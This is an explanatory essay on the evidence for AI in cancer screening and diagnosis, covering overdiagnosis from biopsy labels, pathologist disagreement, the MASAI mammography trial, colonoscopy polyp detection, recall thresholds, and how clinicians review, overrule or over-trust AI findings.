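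Overdiagnosis can also follow an incidental finding, an abnormality on a scan that a doctor ordered for another reason. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, attributes overdiagnosis of kidney cancer to incidental findings, and overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer partly to them. Software that searched every abdominal scan for early tumours would probably produce many more incidental findings. The lung guide suggests monitoring low-risk nodules with repeat low-dose scans, which avoids an immediate invasive procedure and shows whether the nodules are growing.

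### What a system learns from the label "cancer"

Adamson and Welch (2019) argue in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* that AI could make overdiagnosis worse because of the labels it learns from. A developer trains the system on images labelled "cancer" or "not cancer", and the labels usually come from a pathologist who looked at a biopsy. The pathologist judges how the cells and surrounding tissue look at one moment. Their appearance doesn't settle what the tumour will do over the following years, which is what patients want to know.

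Suppose a test set contains 100 cancers, all labeled simply as cancer, though 15 of them would never have harmed anyone. A system that flags all 100 has a sensitivity of 100%, while a better system that flags only the 85 harmful ones scores 85%. Training on labels like these would push the better system to flag the harmless cancers as well. Accuracy measured against such labels therefore can't show whether a system overdiagnoses.

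Adamson and Welch accept that AI would make diagnoses more consistent, but they warn, in a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, that the diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth". They also expect faster and cheaper reading to encourage doctors to examine more tissue from more patients. In the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they add that if AI finds subtler abnormalities on mammograms, doctors will do more biopsies, and pathologists will have to judge subtler changes under the microscope.

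The argument is strongest for systems trained only on cancers found at screening. It applies less to interval cancers, because many of them are found when a woman notices a lump, and cancers found that way are much less likely to be harmless. Google's system flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer. That is lower than its 91% sensitivity for cancers found at screening, but it is better evidence that the system can find cancers that matter.

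### How far pathologists disagree

Pathologists sometimes disagree about whether a sample shows cancer, which suggests that cancer has no sharp boundary under the microscope. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) asked 115 American pathologists to read 60 breast biopsies each, and compared their 6,900 readings with the diagnoses of three experts. The cases included atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer but do not count as cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is confined to the milk ducts.

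| Experts' diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More severe diagnosis | Less severe diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Overall agreement was 75.3%, but it is probably higher in ordinary practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases and the pathologists had only one slide for each and could not ask a colleague. The differences between diagnoses are more informative than the average. Pathologists nearly always agreed about invasive cancer but often disagreed about the early changes that screening tends to find. Even the three experts were unanimous on only 75% of the cases before discussing them.

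Skin cancer shows the same pattern. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies et al., 2025), eight experts reviewed 792 suspicious skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 that the panel finally labelled non-invasive melanoma. A third of invasive melanomas up to one millimetre thick had no majority diagnosis, compared with fewer than 4% of thicker ones.

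When there was no majority, the most experienced of the eight pathologists decided. His decisions account for 37 of the 199 invasive melanoma labels in the dataset. He also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven. An AI trained on these labels would learn his threshold for diagnosing invasive melanoma in doubtful cases, and would have learned a different one if another pathologist had decided them.

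The boundary between a mole and a melanoma can also move over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally called moles. An AI trained on the newer labels would find more melanoma than one trained on the older labels, even if the disease had not changed.

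This evidence supports Adamson and Welch's claim that cancer has no gold standard under the microscope, but it doesn't show how many of the disputed lesions are harmless. Some may be dangerous cancers that one pathologist recognized and another missed. Pathologists can also overdiagnose when they all agree, since a slow-growing prostate cancer in a 90-year-old may look unmistakably like cancer but never harm him.

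### Whether better labels would help

Adamson and Welch propose adding a third label, for biopsies on which pathologists disagree. A varied panel of pathologists would read each training biopsy, and the system would learn to distinguish these cases from unanimous "cancer" and unanimous "not cancer". Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, reports that Adamson and Welch see disagreement as a reason for a further look by the pathologist and possibly for more cautious treatment.

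A third label would at least make the uncertainty visible. Adamson and Welch also say that patients should be more optimistic if pathologists disagreed about their early cancer. This is plausible, but pathologists may disagree for reasons unrelated to how the tumour will behave, such as poor staining. Doctors would need follow-up data before treating disputed cancers less aggressively.

A more ambitious approach is to train AI on what happens to patients instead of on diagnoses, which the neurology review argues would avoid the problem. Capurro, Coghlan and Pires also look to patient data in *How data can help prevent overdiagnosis* (2022). MDedge quotes Capurro suggesting that developers combine the pathologist's definition with the later course of the disease.

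Outcomes would be better labels if researchers could observe them. But most patients diagnosed with cancer are treated, so a good outcome may mean that the treatment worked or that the tumour was harmless. A system trained on these records could learn that small, treated tumours are rarely fatal, but not which ones needed treatment. The most useful records come from patients who chose monitoring over immediate treatment, but doctors usually offer monitoring to people whose tumours already look low-risk. Training on outcomes is worth pursuing, but it doesn't yet solve the problem.

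Developers can make a smaller improvement now by predicting the risk of each breast cancer subtype separately, as *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* recommends. The paper points out that some tools for predicting breast cancer risk treat DCIS and invasive cancer as the same outcome, although some DCIS never becomes invasive.

### Distinctions that change no treatment

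The list of answers Hetairos can give reflects a judgment about relevance. With help from neuropathologists, Jin and colleagues merged the methylation classifier's 184 classes into 102, because some were very rare and others had no established clinical relevance. For example, they merged the glioblastoma subtypes, partly because different parts of the same tumour can belong to different subtypes.

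Merging the classes was sensible, but it affects the reported accuracy, because confusing two merged classes doesn't count as an error. Hetairos also cannot report them separately. If researchers later found a drug that worked for only one of them, the developers would have to separate the labels and retrain the system. Hetairos could not have shown that the distinction mattered, because people had removed it from the training data.

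Jin and colleagues give some evidence that the distinctions they kept are relevant. They applied Hetairos to tumours from patients whose survival they knew. Of these, 165 fell into four subtypes of medulloblastoma, with three-year survival ranging from 58% in the worst subtype to 100% in the best. For high-grade gliomas, survival was 38% in the predicted high-risk group and 55% in the low-risk group, a difference that chance could explain.

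A prognosis can help a family plan, even if treatment stays the same. But a difference in survival between groups of patients doesn't show that doctors should treat them differently. To find out whether they should, researchers would have to compare treatments within each group.

### The MASAI trial

In breast screening, researchers have compared what happens to women screened with and without AI, rather than only checking the AI against labels. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main result for the 105,915 women who remained after 19 were excluded.

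In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. The table combines the final results with counts from the trial's 2025 report by Hernström and colleagues.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
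| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, invasive | 270 | 217 |
| Of these, in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the additional cancers as mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes. AI-supported screening led to only about seven more needless recalls.

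The main measure was the rate of interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the rate with AI had to be clearly below 1.2 times the standard rate.

The measured ratio was 0.88, or 12% fewer interval cancers. The uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of cases. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is roughly

√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151.

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.151), which is 1.34, gives the published 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Since 1.18 is below the limit of 1.2, the trial narrowly established non-inferiority. It did not prove any reduction, because the interval includes 1. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials.

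Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the trial did not establish that the AI caused the reduction. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, credits AI with reducing aggressive and advanced cancers between screens. But Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively, and even the largest could be due to chance.

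The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger (p = 0.031), but it doesn't rule out overdiagnosis, because finding a harmless cancer at screening also raises sensitivity. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%.

Sensitivity is a poor measure of whether a finding matters to the patient, as in situ cancers show. Screening found about 50% more of them in the AI group, but sensitivity for them did not improve, because very few appear between screens in either group. We cannot tell from sensitivity whether finding the extra 23 prevented invasive cancer later or led to needless treatment.

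In the trial, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening than the standard group, but only 11 fewer found afterwards. The other 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found at the next round, that would have caused symptoms later, or that would never have caused harm. If the AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the standard group should have more cancers at later rounds and largely catch up. Lång says that studies of future rounds and of cost-effectiveness will help show the long-term benefits and risks. The comparison will be harder to interpret if the standard group is also screened with AI by then, and many Swedish regions have already begun to use it.

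Two years of follow-up also can't show whether fewer women die of breast cancer. A screening programme short of radiologists still has good reason to consider the MASAI approach, since it greatly reduced the reading workload without a clear loss of safety. The trial gives less support to the claim that AI will save lives.

### Small polyps in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and usually removes any suspicious growths, or polyps, immediately. AI software marks possible polyps on the live video. Some polyps are adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer over many years, although most small ones never do.

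In 2024 Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomized trials with 36,201 colonoscopies. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. They found an average of 0.98 adenomas per colonoscopy with AI and 0.78 without. For advanced growths, which include cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancer, the averages were 0.16 and 0.15, a difference that could be due to chance. In 100 colonoscopies, AI would therefore help doctors find about 20 more adenomas but perhaps one more advanced growth.

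A Spanish trial by Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues (2023) examined whether AI helped doctors find advanced growths in 3,213 people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. Doctors found at least one advanced growth in 34.8% of patients when they used AI and 34.6% when they didn't. They did find more growths of five millimetres or less with AI.

Patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy by a doctor who finds adenomas often, and supporters of the software cite this as evidence for it. In a large American study published in 2014, Corley and colleagues found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk. But doctors with high rates may also examine the bowel more carefully and remove growths more completely, so an AI that raises the rate by finding more tiny polyps may not bring the same benefit.

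Finding more adenomas also has a downside, because patients with more of them often have to return sooner for another colonoscopy. A simulation published in 2025 by Halvorsen and colleagues estimated that using AI in 10,000 screening colonoscopies would prevent 11 bowel cancers and two deaths over ten years, and put 635 more people under surveillance, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that removing the additional small adenomas prevents cancer, which the trials have not shown.

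Three guideline panels came to different conclusions about the software in 2025. One convened by the BMJ made a weak recommendation against routine use, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour, and the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. The panels had much the same trials available, but they disagreed partly about how to weigh a small, uncertain reduction in cancer against many more repeat examinations.

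### The probability that justifies a recall

A simple calculation shows how such a weighing determines a cut-off. Let p be the probability that a woman has cancer, B the benefit of catching the cancer if she has it, and H the harm of a needless recall if she doesn't. Recalling her does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H,

which can be rearranged to

p > H / (H + B).

If catching a cancer is worth 40 times the harm of a needless recall, the threshold is 1 / 41, or 2.4%.

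| Benefit of catching a cancer, compared with the harm of a needless recall | Recall if the probability of cancer is above |
|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 9.1% |
| 40 times as large | 2.4% |
| 100 times as large | 1.0% |

The threshold applies to the individual woman's probability, not to the average across everyone the system flags. The AI's scores must also be well calibrated for the hospital's own patients.

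Each further step, such as a biopsy or an operation, needs its own threshold because each carries a different harm. In GEMINI, 0.8% of Mia's extra flags marked a cancer, which is below the 2.4% threshold, but a flag led first to a quick review that did the woman no harm. Of the women recalled after that review, 20% had cancer, well above the threshold.

Overdiagnosis lowers the benefit of catching a cancer and so raises the threshold. Let d be the share of detected cancers that are harmless, and T the harm of treating one of them. The average benefit is then

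(1 − d) × B − d × T.

Suppose that B is 40 times H and T is 20 times H. If 15% of the cancers are harmless, the average benefit falls to 31 times H, and the threshold rises from 2.4% to 3.1%. If half are harmless, the threshold rises to 9.1%. If two thirds are harmless, the average benefit is zero, and recalling a woman would not be worthwhile even if she certainly had cancer. For a system like the one in MASAI, which raises very few extra false alarms, the share of harmless cancers therefore matters far more than the harm of a recall.

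Studies can measure how often a recall leads to a biopsy, how long the anxiety lasts and how many deaths early treatment prevents, but deciding how many weeks of other women's anxiety are worth accepting to spare one woman a harsher treatment is a value judgment. Whoever chooses the cut-off for recall makes that judgment, even if nobody writes it down. A programme that recalls every woman with at least a 2% probability of cancer is treating one caught cancer as worth at least 49 needless recalls.

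The values should be those of the people who stand to benefit or be harmed, which in screening means the women invited. Most programmes use one cut-off for everyone, so a woman can't choose her own. The programme should involve women in choosing it, including some who have had false alarms and some whose cancers the screening missed. It should show them the expected numbers of each outcome, because a ratio of 40 to 1 is hard to judge on its own. The people who run and pay for the service also need a say, as they do in choosing whom to send for a laboratory test. The developer should not decide, because it has a commercial interest in how many cancers its product finds.

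After a recall, the patient can decide much more for herself. Tikkinen (2025) discusses how medicine sets the cut-offs that define diseases, and urges doctors to watch for commercial influence and to balance evidence-based thresholds against the patient's values.

### Questions to ask about a finding

Before ordering more tests to confirm an AI's finding, a doctor should ask what she would do differently if it were correct. If she would do nothing differently, the finding has little value to the patient, unless he wants to know his prognosis. For example, a biopsy to confirm a more precise tumour subtype may be worthwhile if the subtype determines which drug the patient gets, but not if every subtype gets the same treatment.

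The doctor also needs to know what is likely to happen if the finding is left untreated. For a small lung nodule, she can consider how fast such nodules usually grow and order a second scan a few months later to see whether this one is growing. The patient's age and other illnesses matter as much as the image, since a cancer that takes 15 years to cause symptoms is more likely to harm a patient who is 50 than one who is 90. For a finding that only an AI can detect, there may be no record of what happens to untreated patients. The doctor should then tell the patient that nobody knows what will happen without treatment, rather than assume that earlier treatment is better.

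Even with these answers, the right choice depends partly on what the patient wants. Two women with the same small DCIS may reasonably choose differently if one fears cancer more than surgery and the other would accept some risk to avoid an operation. It is best for doctors to discuss these preferences before the AI checks a scan for diseases unrelated to the patient's visit, because a patient who would rather not have known about a slow-growing cancer can't forget it afterwards.

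## What happens when clinicians review the AI's findings

An AI's finding usually goes to a clinician, who can accept or reject it. Her review protects patients only if she can tell right findings from wrong ones. She may dismiss a cancer that the AI correctly flagged. She may also accept a wrong result even when her own evidence contradicts it, or without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias.

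### Arbitration with an AI as second reader

A companion to the archive study by Kelly and colleagues tested what happens when people review the Google system's flags. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of double reading, using past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London services. The human arm used the recall decisions of the two people who had originally read each mammogram. In the AI arm, the Google system replaced the second reader. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases from both arms under each service's own rules.

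The pairs looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous round. They then saw the first reader's opinion and, in the AI arm, boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The AI gave no score or reason. Only one of the 22 had used AI before, but all had received 100 training cases that showed the AI's answer beside the correct one.

The table shows how many women were recalled in each arm, calculated from the published percentages. Before arbitration, a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

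| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

After arbitration, the AI arm was no worse than the human arm under the study's preset margin of five percentage points. Its sensitivity was 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for the human arm, and its specificity was 96.8%, compared with 96.5%. The AI had flagged many cancers years early, but arbitration cut the AI arm's lead over the human arm from 70 cancers to nine, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

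In the AI arm, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which avoided

0.086 × 44,879 ≈ 3,860 false recalls.

It also cut sensitivity for interval cancers from 32.4% to 8.8%, and for all cancers from 65.4% to 49.2%. Among the 723 women with cancer, that lost

0.162 × 723 ≈ 117 recalls.

Arbitration therefore avoided about 33 false recalls for each cancer recall it lost. In the human arm, the exchange was about 42 to 1.

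Missing one cancer to avoid 33 needless recalls is slightly unfavourable if a programme considers a caught cancer worth 40 needless recalls, but good if it considers one worth 20. This comparison is probably too hard on the arbitrators, because it assumes that each lost recall would have led to an early diagnosis. No service could easily recall 12% of the healthy women it screens, so some review is necessary.

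### The 93 cancers the readers dismissed

The AI had recalled 93 of the 117 women. The other 24 must have been recalled by the first human reader alone, so distrust of the AI can't explain those losses. Of the 93 cancers, the NHS had originally found 13 at screening and 52 at the next round, and 28 were interval cancers.

Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and compared its location with the AI's boxes:

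| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One cancer but not another in the same woman | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In the 36 women whose cancer the AI failed to locate, a reader who found nothing suspicious in the AI's box was right about that area. Recalling these women might still have led to a diagnosis, because a clinic can take further images of the whole breast, but the clinic would have started by looking in the wrong place.

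The false boxes may also have made the correct ones less convincing. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

The readers also had good reason to expect a false alarm. About 14 in 15 arbitrations in the two arms (8,148 of 8,732) concerned women without cancer. When the AI had recalled a woman without cancer, the pairs correctly overruled it in 2,307 of 3,124 cases. They made about 25 correct dismissals for each wrong one. The ratio is about 48 to 1 if only the 48 women in whom the AI had marked a cancer count as wrong dismissals.

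Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the AI-arm cases that went to arbitration. Among the 93 women, readers said that earlier images had changed their decision in about two thirds of the cases where they were available (the paper gives 65.7% in one place and 71% in another). The figure for all AI-arm cases with earlier images was 60%, so the images did not influence these decisions much more than others, and the main difference was that they were available more often.

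As in GEMINI, readers could reasonably dismiss an area that had not changed since the previous screening round. The Google system can't check for such changes. But some cancers grow so slowly that they look unchanged between rounds. Warren and colleagues suggest that this misled some of the readers, although the study did not record the reason for each dismissal.

It is harder to explain why readers dismissed the 24 cancers that the AI had marked without any false boxes. They may have been unable to see what prompted the boxes. If arbitrators recall only women with visible signs of cancer, they will reject any finding that only the AI can detect, however reliable it is. The readers also couldn't tell a strong flag from a borderline one, because every box looked the same.

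Some of the losses had nothing to do with AI. In the human arm, the pairs dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers for which the NHS had actually recalled the women. Two competent panels can disagree about the same mammogram, and these readers knew that their decisions would not affect any patient.

A live Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, found a similar reluctance to act on AI flags. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that among 54,991 women, 5,489 examinations went to a consensus discussion, after which radiologists recalled 1,348 women. They recalled 14.2% of the examinations radiologists had flagged and a smaller share of those the AI had flagged. Among the women recalled, cancer was more common in those flagged by the AI than in those flagged by radiologists. This suggests the panel was too strict with the AI's flags, but it isn't conclusive, because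 a panel that recalls only the most convincing flags will find cancer in a larger share of them.

### When clinicians follow a wrong result

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much wrong AI suggestions could mislead radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories based on how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

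Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking next, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). A team at the University of Nottingham has since run an eye-tracking experiment with a real commercial AI. Ten readers examined 60 cases without the AI and again six weeks later with it (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixated slightly less often on these mammograms, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

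The same readers were not especially inclined to accept the AI's false alarms. On the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. In one woman, the AI marked three areas but gave them scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers marked a false alarm in her images without the AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

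The experiment suggests that readers are at greater risk of error when the AI marks nothing than when it marks too much. Such errors are probably less common in clinical practice than in the experiment, where the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. All the readers also read the cases without AI first, so the order could have affected the results.

### Wrong AI output in lung pathology

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with an AI that was rarely wrong. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases both with and without the AI, PulmoFoundation, in randomized order and at least four weeks apart. The tasks included telling benign tissue from cancer during an operation and finding the organ where a tumour started.

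The trial produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, which fall into four groups:

| Pathologist without AI | AI | Pairs | Pathologist right when using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,347 | 4,327 |
| Wrong | Right | 797 | 473 |
| Right | Wrong | 34 | 22 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 4 |

When pathologists had made the correct diagnosis without the AI and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 12 of 34 cases (35%). They would have changed some diagnoses on a second reading even without the AI. But when the AI was also right, they abandoned a correct diagnosis in only 20 of 4,347 cases (0.5%). That is a far lower rate, even allowing for the AI's errors having been on harder cases.

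The 12 cases in which pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis are a better measure of harm from automation bias than the more alarming 77.5% that Guo and colleagues report. That figure counts the 93 of 120 cases in which the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the AI's error may have changed nothing.

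All of these cases come from eight pathologists' diagnoses of just 15 tumours that the AI misclassified. That is enough to show that automation bias occurred, but not to estimate precisely how often. The AI may also make more errors at other hospitals, because its training included slides from the hospital that ran the trial. On the related task of distinguishing primary from metastatic tumours in surgical specimens, its AUC was about 0.09 to 0.12 lower at two outside hospitals than in the internal test.

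In 324 cases, the pathologist's first diagnosis was wrong, and she still got it wrong after the AI gave the correct one. That is 27 times as many as the 12 cases in which she gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

### Telling the second reader that an AI read first

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers treat the same opinion differently if they know it came from an AI. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A commercial AI had already read half of the mammograms, and another radiologist had read the other half. The researchers also randomly decided whether to tell the reviewer if the first reader was the AI or a radiologist.

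The reviewers did not simply defer to the AI. When they knew that it had read first, they corrected one of its errors in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. Among equally accurate first readings, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reading came from the AI.

This extra scrutiny did not make the AI a better first reader than the humans overall. Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time after an AI reading and 85.0% after a human one. The AI raised many more false alarms, with a specificity of 71.5% compared with 84.5% for the human first readers, and the reviewers did not remove enough of them to make up the difference.

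The reviewers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, but none that a human first reader had flagged. Seven of the 13 dismissals came when they knew about the AI and six when they didn't, so there is no sign that disclosure caused them, though the numbers are small. Disclosure seems worthwhile, but it needs testing in ordinary screening, because the study had a very high proportion of cancers and provided no earlier images. One of the study's authors also works for the AI's maker.

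Across human and AI first readings, the reviewers were better at rejecting false alarms than at finding cancers the first reader had missed. They rejected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). This is consistent with the Nottingham experiment, in which unmarked cancers were the main problem.

### Whether a clinician with AI does better than either alone

The pathologists in the lung trial were right 83.2% of the time without the AI and 91.7% with it. The AI alone was right 97.7% of the time. Pathologists using the AI therefore did better than pathologists alone but worse than the AI alone, so a hospital judging the combination should ask for both comparisons.

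The same pattern appears in research on many other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine. They measured the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

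One team ran the same experiment on different tasks with an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds well can accept the AI's help with a bird that is hard to identify and reject an obvious mistake, but people who can barely recognize a fake review have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

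The condition for a gain can be written down. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. The accuracy of the combination is

a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × r,

which is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if

(1 − a) × r > a × w.

In the lung trial, the pathologists corrected 26 of the AI's 120 errors (r = 22%). They gave a wrong diagnosis in 344 of the 5,144 cases where the AI was right (w = 6.7%). To outperform the AI, they would have had to get fewer than 26 of those 5,144 cases wrong.

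The same reviewers could improve a weaker AI's results. If the AI were right in 700 of 1,000 cases, they would correct about 65 of its 300 errors and overturn about 47 of its 700 right answers. A hospital therefore can't assume that a reviewer who improves one system's results will improve those of a more accurate one.

Higher accuracy isn't enough to show that the AI should work alone. The formula for accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless recall. Reviewers may also catch rare problems, such as an unsuitable image, that don't appear in a trial with carefully prepared cases.

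Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) analysed 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. The analysis is a useful replication, but it doesn't directly concern medical imaging.

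Both analyses offer some support for dividing a task between people and AI instead of having both make the whole decision. In the 2026 analysis, this arrangement was associated with larger gains, but only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance.

### Which clinicians benefit

In the lung trial, the four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points on average and the four senior ones gained 4.4. Every junior gained more than every senior. This makes sense when the AI is nearly always right, because people who make more errors can gain more by following it.

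In 2024, Yu and colleagues analysed how AI affected 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, specialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit, and the weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more. Wrong AI predictions made the radiologists' performance worse. A hospital would therefore do better to test its own radiologists with and without AI than to assume that AI will help the junior ones.

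An earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) helps explain why radiologists often gain so little from AI. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own assessment, although both were based on the same image. If a faint shadow misleads the radiologist and the AI in the same way, their agreement is weak evidence and should not make her much more confident.

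### Losing skill after working with AI

Automation bias affects doctors while they use the AI. Using it may also make them worse at doing the task without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for detecting polyps. Once the AI was introduced, the doctors used it in some colonoscopies but not in others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

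The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. That is a drop of six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%.

The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI and did not randomly assign patients to colonoscopy with or without AI. If the doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have polyps, the patients examined without it would have had fewer polyps.

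The doctors had also become busier, which might have lowered detection. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert noted that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. AI usually raises this rate in randomized trials, so something else had probably changed as well.

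Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes thousands of procedures to acquire. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark polyps, and so searched less actively when it was off. In a published reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov, two Israeli gastroenterologists, cite earlier research on automation bias. A habit of waiting for the software might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but nobody followed these doctors long enough to find out.

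Hospitals count on clinicians to catch the AI's errors. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that this oversight could weaken if clinicians put less effort into their own decisions. A hospital can check for this by having its doctors do some cases without the AI and recording their detection rates. It should compare those rates with the rates of doctors who haven't started using the AI, to separate the AI's effect from other changes.

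### What reviewers need

A reviewer should have the information that the AI lacks, including earlier images and the patient's history. A family history of breast cancer, for example, might justify recalling a patient for a sign that would otherwise be too faint. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, clinical information improved radiologists' accuracy, but AI predictions did not consistently improve it.

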